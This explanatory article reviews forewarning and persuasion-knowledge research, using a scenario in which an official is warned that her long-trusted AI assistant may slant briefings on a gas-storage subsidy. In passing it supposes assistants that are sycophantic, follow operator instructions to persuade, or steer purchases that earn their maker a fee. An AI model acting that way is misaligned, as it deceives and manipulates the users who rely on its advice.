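# Forewarning and persuasion knowledge when the persuader is a trusted long-term adviser

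## What are forewarning and persuasion knowledge, and why is a trusted adviser a hard case?

Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to influence them. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mainly to find out whether a warning makes people harder to persuade. In most of their experiments, the persuader was a stranger with a single message. A warning may not work the same way when the advice comes from a source people know well and depend on, such as a family doctor, a financial adviser or, more recently, an AI assistant.

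Suppose a senior official in an energy ministry has used the same AI assistant every working day for a year. It summarises consultation responses, drafts her letters and once caught an error in a budget table that two of her staff had missed. One afternoon the ministry's security office tells her that the assistant may be slanted on one policy, a proposed subsidy for gas storage. The next morning she opens its briefing on that subsidy, which looks like all the others it has written.

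The security office has given her a rather incomplete forewarning. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, a review of the experiments up to 1999, separate two kinds. With a warning of intent, listeners learn that the source wants to change their minds, for example "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes". With a warning of topic and position, listeners learn what the message will be about and which side it will take. The official has heard only the topic. Hass and Grady, in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, gave some participants only the topic and treated this as a separate condition.

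The word "slanted" also leaves open whether anyone means to persuade her. An assistant can lean one way because its operator told it to or because its training data leaned that way. It can also lean towards the user through what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and validate the user even when the user is wrong. If that is the fault here, the briefing will favour whatever she already thought about gas storage, and she will struggle to see it as an attempt at persuasion.

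How a person can respond to a warning depends on what it says. If the security office had told her that the briefing would favour the subsidy, she could have spent Tuesday evening on the case against it. Psychologists call this counterarguing, which means thinking of reasons against a message before or while receiving it. Wood and Quinn expect it most on subjects with immediate consequences for the listener, where people already have a motive to think hard. If a warning says only that someone will try to persuade her, she has nothing to argue against until the message arrives. But it can still cause what the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966 as reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense a threat to their freedom to decide. Reactance requires no thought about the subject, so she can resent an attempt to persuade her before she knows what the persuader wants.

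A warning can also move people towards the persuader's position before the message arrives, an effect called preemptive agreement. The psychologists McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that people do this to protect their self-esteem, since someone who has already shifted a little cannot feel duped later. If the official knows that the assistant argues well, she may decide before hearing its argument that the subsidy always had some merit. Robert Cialdini and colleagues instead thought that people move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the messages in these experiments usually opposed the listener's own view, so a step towards the middle was also a step towards the persuader.

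Forewarning is an event, and the person brings persuasion knowledge to it. This term, from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), covers what a person believes about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to respond to them. The idea comes from consumer research, and *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) still describes it in terms of what consumers know about marketers' tactics and assume about their aims. The official probably has plenty of persuasion knowledge about gas lobbyists, such as who pays them and which numbers they like to quote. She may have almost none about slanted AI briefings. The warning gave her a reason for suspicion, but no way to know whether to look for false figures, a missing option, or a flattering choice of baseline year.

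Sometimes the information comes from the adviser's side, as a disclosure. A conflict-of-interest disclosure states that an adviser stands to gain from particular advice, as when a broker admits to earning commission on a fund. AI systems have added two more forms. An identity label only identifies the source as an AI, which the official already knew. An intent disclosure describes what an operator has instructed an AI to persuade the user of, and how. That would help her much more than what the security office could offer, but it requires an operator who knows about the slant and is willing to admit it.

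### How researchers measure the effect of a warning

Experimenters usually compare people who got a warning with people who did not. They report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical individual is from the group's average.

Say 200 people read an argument for the gas subsidy and then rate their support for it from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, got a warning first. The unwarned half average 60, the warned half average 56, and the standard deviation in each half is 20 points. Then

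d = (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the warned and unwarned groups overlap almost completely. If the ratings follow a bell curve and you pick one reader at random from each group, the warned reader will be less persuaded about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. At 0.8, it would be about 71 times.

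A warning with a small d can still remove a large share of an argument's effect. If people who read no argument average 50, the argument moved unwarned readers by 10 points and warned readers by 6, so the warning removed two fifths of its effect. The d also depends on how spread out the scores are. The same 4-point difference in a group with a standard deviation of 10 would give a d of 0.4.

An experiment of this size is also imprecise. With 100 people in each half, the margin of error around that 0.2 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, a range that includes zero. To get a more precise estimate, researchers use meta-analysis, in which they collect every study of a question they can find, convert the results to a common measure such as d, and average them, giving larger studies more weight. Suppose three studies find effects of 0.1 with 400 people, 0.3 with 160 and 0.5 with 40. The plain average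 is 0.3, but the average weighted by number of people is 0.18, because the largest study found the smallest effect. Researchers can also group the studies, for instance by kind of warning, to see whether the effect changes.

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured after the warning but before the message, when preemptive agreement would appear, and one of attitudes measured after the message. They included only studies that gave the warning within 15 minutes of the message. That rule was sensible for their purpose, but their averages do not cover briefings that come a day or months after the warning.

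### How an adviser differs from a one-time persuader

The official's ongoing relationship with the assistant is a bigger difference than the gap of a night. She has read more than 200 of its briefings and expects another on Thursday. Wood and Quinn point out that theories about how attitudes shift in anticipation of a message typically assume brief dealings with unknown people, in which the listener is managing a momentary threat to self-image. The official also has a track record to judge the assistant by, made up of past advice whose quality she could check. The budget error is part of that record because she could go back to the table and see that the assistant was right. Her being pleased with the summary of 900 consultation responses that nobody else ever read doesn't make it part of the record.

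She also asked for the briefing. Wood and Quinn's everyday example of a warning is a telephone salesperson's overly friendly greeting, which reveals that a sales pitch is coming. Requested advice comes with no such cue, and much of it is good, which is why people keep requesting it. People also often want advice because they have not yet made up their minds, whereas the experiments in the meta-analyses warned people about messages that contradicted a view they already held. Psychologists expect a warning to create resistance partly by prompting people to strengthen their existing view, which an official with no opinion on gas storage cannot do.

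An adviser is also a hard case because sound and slanted advice can come mixed together. A reader who rejects everything in an advertisement loses little, because all of it is persuasion. The briefing, however, might contain forty statements, thirty-eight of which any fair-minded analyst would have written. The slant could be in the other two, in the order of the options, or in an option that the assistant left out. If she argues against everything, she will throw away good information along with the bad. This makes the usual measure, in which less agreement means more protection, a poor fit for advisers. A warning about an adviser succeeds when the person discounts the slanted part and keeps the rest, so experimenters have to measure both.

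Finally, rejecting a trusted adviser is harder than hanging up on a salesperson. If the official puts the briefing aside, someone has to write another before the minister's meeting. A patient who doubts a family doctor has to find another, and may well have to face the first again next month.

### AI assistants as everyday advisers

Polls show that Americans are using AI more, but their estimates of how much vary. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about 49% had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one daily (reported in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found in May that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* put the share using AI at least six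 days a week at 8% in March and 19% in August. The Elon poll found a larger share using AI in the past week than Pew found had ever used it, so the pollsters must have asked about different things or reached different people. A fair estimate is that about a fifth of US adults use AI daily.

Some of this use is plainly for advice. Among chatbot users in the Pew survey, 38% had used one for work tasks and 20% for medical advice. Users told Rainie and Anderson that chatbots had given them better advice than family or friends might have, though 22% had at some point felt manipulated. People can evidently use chatbots daily without much trust in the companies that make them. ABC News also cites a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users.

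Since September 2026 the large companies have also been selling assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's are called Dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which of the user's accounts they can access, and that OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that they can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, but that purchases in ChatGPT need the user's approval. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots will learn what matters to the user and find ways to help before the user asks. It has switched them on by default for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations.

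*Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes Meta's rival product in similar terms, as an agent that suggests ideas and helps people meet their goals. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, and a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The fee would give the company behind the adviser a stake in whether the user buys, which is the kind of interest that conflict-of-interest disclosures are meant to reveal.

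An assistant of this kind can influence a purchase without arguing for it. It chooses which three flights or sellers the user sees, and the user approves one. But nobody outside the companies has had a Dot or a Muse for much more than three months, so a relationship as long as the official's is so far possible only with an older kind of assistant.

### Why trust might weaken a warning

A warning about an adviser could lose force in at least five ways. All are hypotheses, and more than one could be true of the same person.

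The official may remember the warning but never notice a persuasion attempt, because she is expecting a sales pitch and gets a table of costs. If this is the problem, a warning that describes the tactic should work better than one that mentions only that the advice is slanted.

She may notice that the briefing is slanted but attribute the slant to good motives. People let a doctor press them because they assume the doctor is on their side. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly introduced Dots as a helper that "always has your back" and likened handing them work to delegating to a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A warning that names a motive, such as a fee, ought to be more effective here than one that doesn't.

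She may also forget the warning. This is unlikely by Wednesday morning but quite likely by March, when gas storage comes up again during a briefing about something else. Repeating the warning would help her remember it but do little for the other problems.

The track record may outweigh the warning, because she has had one sentence from the security office and a year of useful work from the adviser. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much of that work she could check and whether any of it concerned gas storage.

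The last possibility is that the minister believes the warning but follows the advice anyway because refusing is awkward. With a human adviser, the awkwardness is partly social, since turning down the advice can look like an accusation. That part may shrink with an AI system, but refusing is still hard when she needs a paper by noon. A study that records only opinions would miss this failure, because she would report believing the warning even though she signed off on the advice.

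Trust could also have the opposite effect. Someone who has read 200 of an adviser's briefings may see at once that the 201st is different, whereas a stranger's slant is hard to spot because the reader has nothing to compare it with. People may also react more sharply to a warning about a source they relied on than to one about a salesperson they never believed.

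## How much does a warning protect people from an unfamiliar persuader?

A warning moderately reduces how much a stranger's message persuades people when the message arrives within a few minutes of the warning. Wood and Quinn found 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people after both had received the same message. On average, the warned people ended up further from the persuader's position (d = −0.38, with a margin of error from −0.48 to −0.28). A randomly chosen warned person would be less persuaded than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 61% of the time.

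The individual studies disagree a good deal. Two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 1992 found an effect of about −1.5, which is enormous for social psychology. In Hollander's 1974 study, which tried to interest college freshmen in joining the Peace Corps, the warned students were slightly more persuaded than the unwarned ones. When Wood and Quinn left out these three results, the average moved only to −0.34. That calculation treats every difference between studies as chance. A second one, which allows for real differences, gave −0.42, with a wider margin of −0.63 to −0.22. So the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but a new experiment could easily find an effect half or twice as large.

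### How much of the message gets through

Seven studies also had a group that heard neither the warning nor the message. Compared with that group, people who got both moved towards the persuader by 0.21. This result is the usual basis for saying that a warning weakens a message without cancelling it. That claim is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The margin of error around the 0.21, from 0.06 to 0.37, applies only to those seven studies. When Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between studies, they got an average of 0.23 and a margin from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes zero.

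It is tempting to combine −0.38 and 0.21 and work out what share of the message a warning removes. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, so it is better to look at single experiments that had both comparison groups. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, the warned people ended up 0.54 below the unwarned audience and 0.85 above people who had heard nothing. The message alone must therefore have moved people by about

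0.85 + 0.54 = 1.39,

and the warning removed 0.54 of that, or 39%. The same sum gives 34% for Hass and Grady's experiment and 70% for one by Romero and colleagues from 1996. These are rough figures. They come from groups of 20 to 76 people and assume that opinions were about equally spread out in each group.

Two other experiments with both comparisons do not fit the pattern. In Hollander's, the warning did not reduce the message's effect. In the one by Dean and colleagues (1971), the warned people ended up more opposed to the message than people who had never heard it. Apart from such exceptions, a warning about a stranger seems to remove between a third and two thirds of the message's effect.

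### Inside the experiments

In 1975, Hass and Grady ran one of the best-known of these experiments, using a tape-recorded argument for raising the New York subway fare to 50 cents. Some participants read beforehand that the tape was "designed to change your mind", a warning of intent. Others read that it would advocate a 50-cent fare, a warning of topic and position. A third group learned only the topic. Hass and Grady gave some of the warnings just before the tape and others ten minutes ahead, and a control group of 20 heard the tape with no warning. Quinn and Wood quote the wording of the warnings in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, a chapter in *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), edited by Knowles and Linn.

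People who were warned of the speaker's intent, or of the topic and position, just before the tape were less persuaded than the control group by 0.41, although the sample was so small that the margin of error includes zero. When the warning came ten minutes before the tape, the difference was 0.76. Wood and Quinn left the group warned only of the topic out of both figures. They couldn't analyse topic-only warnings separately because they found no other study that had tested one and then measured attitudes after the message. The ministry official got a topic-only warning, so there is almost no evidence on how much it should have helped her.

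Freedman and Sears had already varied the wait in 1965. High-school students read that an expert would argue for limits on teenage driving, an unwelcome proposal. Some heard the argument immediately, while others heard it five to ten minutes later, after a short questionnaire and a wait. Compared with students who heard no argument, those who heard it immediately moved 0.16 towards the expert's position, and those who waited moved 0.09. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Because the comparison group heard nothing, the study cannot separate the warning's effect on the students' resistance from the effect of their age.

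Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 experiment shows more clearly when a warning works. They warned 57 college students that a message arguing for a new university policy was meant to persuade them, and gave 59 others the same message without the warning. Some students believed the policy would take effect soon, and others believed it would take effect in the distant future, presumably after they had left. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 among students who expected to live under the policy, but by only 0.17 among the rest. Because the warning revealed only the intent to persuade, students could not have prepared a case against the policy beforehand, so they must have done most of their resisting while receiving the message.

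The same two psychologists had studied preparation in 1977. They warned students that they would hear an argument for comprehensive final-year exams, and asked them to write down their thoughts while they waited. After hearing the argument, these students were 0.74 more opposed to the exams than students who had heard no argument. This result, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, is rare in the warning studies. It suggests that the students' own arguments had persuaded them more than the speaker's did.

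### Why counterarguing seems to carry the effect

If a warning works by getting people to argue back, it should work better when they have a reason to think and worse when something stops them. Wood and Quinn tested this by grouping the experiments by what happened between the warning and the message and by how much the topic mattered to the listener. The averages below all come from attitudes measured after the message.

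| Condition | Average d | Margin of error | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies with an unwarned audience | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 | 17 |
| Topic with consequences for the listener soon | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 | 6 |
| Topic without such consequences | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 | 6 |
| Listing one's thoughts after the warning | −0.64 | −0.94 to −0.33 | 3 |
| Distracting task after the warning | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 | 3 |
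| Short questionnaire, then a wait | 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.23 | 3 |

The distraction results are the most convincing, even though they come from only three experiments. In each, the researchers gave some of the warned people an unrelated task before the message arrived. Knowles and Linn's book gives mathematical and verbal problems as examples of such tasks. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the warning reduced persuasion by 1.50 when people were free to think. When they were busy, the effect disappeared and if anything reversed, to 0.56 in the persuader's favour. In their second experiment, the effect went from −1.57 to 0.12, and in the experiment by Romero and colleagues it went from −0.69 to 0.06. If people resisted simply because they resented an attempt to change their minds, it is hard to see why an unrelated task would stop them.

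The thought-listing figure is less certain than it looks in the table. Its difference from the overall average could well be due to chance (p = .11, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if listing thoughts made no difference). But two of the three studies compared warned people with people who had heard no message. This is a harder test than comparing them with unwarned people who heard the message, because the message had usually persuaded some of that group. The true effect of listing thoughts may therefore be stronger than −0.64.

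I would not lean too heavily on the −0.92 either.

Much of it comes from the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which found effects of −2.31 and −2.70 with only 10 and 20 people in each group. Without them, the weighted average for involving topics is about −0.6. Dean and colleagues' experiment found the opposite pattern, with the warning having more effect on a message about annual chest X-rays, which Wood and Quinn classed as uninvolving, than on one about the election of a disliked politician. But four of the other five experiments show a clear gap in the expected direction, and so does the fifth if one counts Apsler and Sears (1968), where warned people with nothing at stake were much more persuaded than unwarned ones.

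Across all the studies, Wood and Quinn found no sign that a wait between the warning and the message increased resistance. Earlier reviewers had considered a few minutes' wait important because it gives people time to prepare. In the three experiments that varied the wait directly, by Freedman and Sears, Hass and Grady, and Petty and Cacioppo in 1977, people who waited did resist more, by 0.34. All three used topics that the participants cared about, such as bus fares and exams. Time seems to help people who already want to argue, while people who don't care about the topic spend it thinking about something else.

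Reactance explains this less well. If people resist because they feel their freedom is threatened, a warning of intent should work best, since it makes the threat explicit. Yet the effects were similar, at −0.45 for warnings of intent alone, −0.42 for warnings of topic and position, and −0.39 for warnings that gave all three pieces of information. Wood and Quinn did not rule out reactance, because hardly any of the experimenters had measured what their participants felt. Fukada did, and his warned participants reported more concern about manipulation before the message. Hass and Grady also believed that a warning of intent could make people resistant whatever the topic.

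A later experiment gives some support to the idea that people can resist persuasion with little mental effort. In *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies* (2014), researchers reminded people of a time when someone had tried to influence them. The reminder helped them resist as much as an explicit warning did, and it took less effort. So counterarguing probably explains most of the older results but isn't the only way people can resist.

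### Preemptive agreement

All of these results describe people who have already heard the message. In 20 studies, researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. Warned people had instead moved towards the persuader's position by 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.46. This shift is about as large as the resistance that appears after the message.

McGuire and Millman's explanation is that people give way early to protect their self-esteem. This is less far-fetched than it first sounds, because people need not be aware that they are doing it. If they were aware, it would probably fail, since giving way early on purpose would not make them feel less gullible.

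This account implies that people should shift most when they expect to be persuaded, and the results fit. The average shift was 0.71 when the warning named an expert and −0.04 when it named a peer. People also shifted more when they heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter vouched for it (0.34). The difference between experts and peers is hard to interpret, however, because the peer figure comes from only three studies. The studies with experts also tended to use factual topics and to give the warning in person or on tape, and Wood and Quinn found larger shifts under both of those conditions.

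The evidence gives less support to Robert Cialdini's rival explanation, that people move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded. They would need to know only the topic to do this, but in the three studies that announced only a topic, attitudes hardly moved (0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero). People trying to look open-minded should also shift most when they expect to face others. Yet participants who expected to defend their views in public did not shift at all, while those who expected to fill in a private questionnaire shifted by 0.40. Cialdini's explanation is probably right for people who expect to discuss a topic they care little about with someone who disagrees. In two studies, people in this situation moved a long way towards the other person's view (0.87).

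Preemptive agreement also seems to involve little thought about the subject. It persisted in the two studies that distracted people, and it disappeared when people had to write down their thoughts. On topics with consequences for the listener, warned people moved away from the persuader's position even before the message came (−0.31).

The most telling evidence comes from seven studies in which the experimenters announced a message and then cancelled it. After the cancellation, warned people's attitudes were almost the same as everyone else's (a difference of 0.08, with a margin from −0.09 to 0.25). If the warning had changed their attitudes by teaching them something, for instance that an expert disagreed with them, the change should have lasted, since the expert still disagreed. The result makes more sense if they had been preparing to hear the message and wanted to avoid the embarrassment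 of giving in to it, which was no longer possible once it was cancelled. Similarly, in two studies, people who learned of a message that only others would hear did not change their minds.

The cancellation result is less clear for experts. In two experiments with expert sources by Hass and Mann (1976), warned people shifted toward the expert's position by 1.01 and 1.16 while waiting. After the cancellation, they were still 0.49 and 0.57 closer to it than the control groups were. The groups were small and both margins of error include zero, so these differences may be noise. But they would also appear if about half of the shift had been ordinary deference to an expert.

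In most experiments the early agreement disappears once the message has arrived. McGuire and Millman measured both stages, using topics such as the difficulty of finding a cure for cancer. Their warned participants were 0.24 closer to the persuader before the message, but after it they were as persuaded as people who had read it without a warning. Early agreement can still do harm if someone has to commit herself between the warning and the message. If a colleague asks the official for her provisional view an hour before the briefing arrives, she may already have moved towards the persuader's position when she answers.

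The wording of a warning therefore matters. A summary of Quinn and Wood's chapter for fraud-prevention workers advises them to point out the threat to a person's beliefs, encourage thought about the specific issue, and give the warning where nothing distracts from it. It also advises against threatening the person's self-image, because people who worry about looking gullible may agree with the persuader in advance. A security office would take that risk if it told an official that a source is brilliantly persuasive and has fooled many people.

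Wood and Quinn found no difference between experts and peers in how much a warning helped after the message. This finding is based on little evidence, so it offers little reassurance to people whose adviser is an expert. Of the 17 studies, only one used a peer throughout, and two others varied the source within the experiment. The rest used experts or did not specify the source. Only a very large difference would have shown up in that comparison.

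### How other reviews compare

William Benoit had published a smaller meta-analysis in 1998. In 12 studies, he found that warned people were less persuaded, with an average correlation, r, of .18. A correlation runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and for two groups of equal size it converts to an effect size as

d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

An r of .18 converts to a d of about 0.37, almost exactly what Wood and Quinn found five years later. They started from Benoit's studies and added to them, so the two results are not independent. The two reviews disagree about what makes a warning stronger or weaker. Benoit concluded that the effect was much the same under all the conditions he compared. In their chapter for Knowles and Linn, Quinn and Wood reply that 12 studies gave him little chance of finding any differences. They are probably right, although some of their own comparisons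 rest on only two or three studies.

Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis, *How to Unring the Bell*, is about correcting misinformation, which is a different problem. Forewarnings had an average effect of r = .16 (d ≈ 0.32), and rebuttals, which tell people what is wrong with a false claim, had an average effect of r = .38 (d ≈ 0.82). The gap makes sense if both work mainly through counterarguing, because a rebuttal supplies the counterargument, while people who are only warned have to think of it themselves. But somebody has to know which claim is false before they can rebut it, and the ministry's security office suspected a slant without being able to point to a single wrong sentence.

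Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret because practical programmes rarely use a warning alone. School anti-smoking programmes, for instance, warn pupils about pressure from friends and advertisers and also teach them how to refuse. Knowles and Linn's book reports that the better programmes reduce smoking, but nobody knows how much of the reduction comes from the warning. Results are more mixed for "adwatches", in which television news programmes criticise political advertisements and put labels such as "misleading" over the pictures. Adwatches made viewers more sceptical in some tests, but in others viewers remembered the advertisement's arguments better and thought more highly of the candidate, perhaps because the programme had repeated the arguments but done little to refute them.

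Wood and Quinn also found more resistance in more recent studies. The increase was about 0.015 standard deviations per year, which would add up to about half a standard deviation between 1961 and 1996. They noted a similar trend in conformity experiments, so people may have become harder to influence in general. But the two very large effects from Chen and colleagues date from 1992, near the end of the period, and may account for much of the increase.

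### What the experiments left out

The 17 studies averaged 95 participants each, and the newest appeared in 1996. The warnings came at most 15 minutes before the message, and usually much closer to it. Participants received one message, and the experimenters measured their attitudes almost immediately afterward. One researcher, Dean, measured them again after two weeks, but Wood and Quinn left those measurements out because they had no others to combine them with.

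Wood and Quinn also had no category for sources the listener already knew, although they recorded whether each source was a peer or someone of higher standing, such as an expert. They left out studies of how much people liked a source unless those studies also measured opinions on the message's topic. Their estimate of −0.38 is therefore a starting point for familiar and liked sources, and the effect for them may be larger or smaller.

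The listeners also all had a view to defend, unlike the official. The results for topics people cared little about, where warnings had no effect on average, may not apply to her either, because she cares about the outcome even though she has not made up her mind.

Wood and Quinn also excluded experiments in which the message argued both sides, as a competent briefing does. In the studies they included, the effect of a warning did not differ detectably between strong and weak arguments. This is weak evidence because there were so few studies, but it gives no reason to think that warnings made people better judges of an argument.

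## How do people recognise a persuasion attempt, and what do they do next?

In the forewarning experiments, a researcher told people that persuasion was coming, but outside the laboratory people mostly have to notice it for themselves. Even after Tuesday's warning, the official has to decide on Wednesday whether a sentence about gas storage in the briefing is meant to sway her or just to inform her. Friestad and Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994 to describe how people make such judgements and act on them. They argued that earlier theories of persuasion had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders.

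### Three kinds of knowledge

The model describes an encounter between a persuader, called the agent, and the person they try to persuade, called the target. The target has three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge concerns the subject, such as what it costs to store gas. Agent knowledge concerns the agent's character, abilities and aims, and ranges from a stereotype (car salespeople are pushy) to detailed experience of one person. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about tactics, whether they work, whether they are fair and how to respond to them. The agent also has topic and persuasion knowledge, along with beliefs about the target.

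People who have little of one kind of knowledge can rely on another. A car buyer who knows nothing about gearboxes cannot judge whether an extended warranty is worth the money, but may know that salespeople often earn commission on warranties. A mechanic buying the same car can ignore the salesperson's motives and use their knowledge of gearboxes to judge the warranty.

None of this knowledge has to be correct. A customer who wrongly believes that a pharmacist earns commission on a cough syrup will distrust the recommendation as much as if the commission existed. The model describes how people respond to what they believe, so it can explain both misplaced and justified suspicion.

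### When an act changes meaning

Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when someone comes to see a familiar act as a tactic.

Suppose a couple have had the same financial adviser for nine years. He rings every January, asks after their children by name, and then goes through their savings. They have always taken the question about the children as good manners. Then a friend who used to work at his firm tells them that its advisers keep notes on clients' children, because parents who have just talked about their children are more willing to buy an education savings plan. Even if the next call is word for word the same, the couple will now hear the question as the start of a sales pitch.

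They may stop listening to what he says about the plan, start wondering why he brought it up, and think back to the year they bought one. They will probably also think less of him, since his interest in the children was part of their evidence that he was on their side. What they do about the plan depends on their topic knowledge. If they know that it charges 1.5% a year and that a similar fund charges 0.3%, they can work out that the difference on £20,000 is £240 a year and decide whether the plan is worth that. If they know nothing about fees, they can judge the plan only by the tactic, and may cancel one that suited them. They could also be wrong about the adviser, who may be both following the firm's script and fond of the children.

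In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) tested a change of meaning experimentally, using the fact that asking people whether they intend to do something changes whether they do it. In a 1980 study by Sherman, 4% of a control group volunteered three hours to the American Cancer Society, compared with 31% of people he had first asked to predict whether they would. Williams and colleagues suspected that such questions work because people don't think of a question as persuasion.

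Researchers asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the following week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a small tag naming a sponsor, either a professional body such as the American Dental Association or an invented trade group such as the Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. A week later, 205 students reported what they had done.

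| Who asked the question | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor named | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Professional body | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group with a financial interest | 1.75 | 3.74 |

When the sponsor had an obvious interest, the question about fatty food lost most of its effect, and the question about flossing backfired. Students who thought a manufacturer was asking reported flossing about a quarter as often as students who had not been asked. The drop is so large that some may have under-reported out of irritation. But if they did floss less, persuasion knowledge made them worse off, because flossing is just as good for the teeth when a manufacturer recommends it.

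Williams and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when they explained it to people beforehand, so people can learn to see even an innocent-looking question as a tactic. This matters for assistants that end a reply by asking what the user plans to do next.

### Why suspicion often fails to arise

People can know a tactic well and still not think of it when someone uses it on them. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied when shoppers become suspicious of a salesperson. They varied how easily an ulterior motive came to mind, and compared shoppers, who were busy with the conversation, to observers, who only watched.

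Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes how the research used flattery by a salesperson. Both shoppers and observers judged the salesperson less sincere for a compliment made before the purchase, when its purpose was obvious. The purpose was less obvious when the compliment came after the customer had paid, and shoppers then tended to take it at face value, though observers were still suspicious.

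Campbell and Kirmani's explanation is that people judge others in two steps. They form a quick impression (she seems nice), then, if they have attention to spare, correct it for the situation (she is also trying to sell me a coat). A busy person often stops after the impression. This fits the forewarning experiments in which an unrelated task removed the effect of a warning. According to Xing's notes, busy shoppers became suspicious again when they were reminded of ulterior motives in general, in a setting unrelated to shops, but not when they were reminded of persuasion tactics.

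The observers may have been wrong, since a salesperson who compliments a customer after the sale may well mean it. Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020), in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, found over five studies that people with a strong urge to make sense of their surroundings perceive more persuasion, both where it exists and where it doesn't. A test of persuasion knowledge should therefore include some honest messages, to see whether people can tell the difference or are suspicious of everything.

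If the result extends to written advice, the official would find it hard to notice a slant in the briefing, because she reads it to make a decision, usually with a deadline, and the assistant has no visible stake in the answer. A colleague who read it with no decision to make would have a better chance of noticing.

Sagarin and colleagues found in 2002 that people think they are harder to persuade than their peers, so even after learning about a tactic, they may conclude that it works only on others. They resisted better once the researchers had corrected this belief. This overconfidence also affects a common measure of persuasion knowledge, a six-item scale that Bearden, Hardesty and Rose published in 2001. People rate themselves on statements such as "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy", so someone who is easily fooled and doesn't know it could score highly.

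### Getting something out of a persuader

In Friestad and Wright's model, the target of persuasion has her own goals, and resisting is only one way to reach them. They describe consumers who use sales pitches to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. A shopper who wants a good laptop by Friday may be happy to let a salesperson persuade her, as long as she ends up with a good one.

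In 2004, Kirmani and Campbell studied how consumers respond to persuasion attempts. They interviewed consumers, ran experiments, and had 36 business students keep an online diary of persuasion attempts for six weeks. They identified 15 response strategies and sorted them into two roles. People acting as "sentries" guard against a persuader. They read up on the product beforehand, bring a friend who is better at haggling, confront the salesperson or walk out. People acting as "seekers" try to make use of the persuader. They ask questions, test the salesperson's knowledge, state their budget so that they aren't shown expensive models, or reward good service. The same person can switch between the roles in a single conversation. One customer said that a saleswoman clearly wanted to make a sale but went about it by being helpful, and the customer seemed content with that.

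The seeker and sentry roles overlap. In *The Use of Persuasion Management Strategies by Identity-Vulnerable Consumers*, Zayer and Otnes studied urban heterosexual men shopping for clothes and grooming products. These men used three seeker strategies that Kirmani and Campbell had not listed, and used some of the sentry strategies to get help. For instance, reading up before a visit can protect a shopper from bad advice or help him get better advice.

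Thinking about a persuader's tactics can increase trust. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reported four studies in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge found a message more credible. When the persuader used a credible tactic, these people also thought better of the persuader and the product. Most researchers had previously assumed that persuasion knowledge and scepticism go together.

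A customer who asks why a company offers a ten-year guarantee may conclude that the company expects the product to last. In Kirmani's earlier experiments, people reasoned similarly about advertising budgets. They took expensive advertising as a sign that the maker believed in the product, but when the spending looked excessive, they began to wonder what was wrong with the product.

More persuasion knowledge does not necessarily make people more resistant to an adviser. An official who knows how lobbyists write will welcome a briefing that cites its sources and sets out the opposing case. She is generally right to value these features, but a slanted briefing can have them too.

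### How large the effects are

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) is a meta-analysis of the consumer studies. A retail-marketing blog post, *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), summarises its results from 171 data sets. According to the post, people who realise someone is trying to persuade them form worse impressions and are less willing to buy, and persuasion knowledge halves the persuasive effect of advertising. A forewarning seems to remove a similar share of a message's effect, but the blogger doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the reduction, so the match may be a coincidence.

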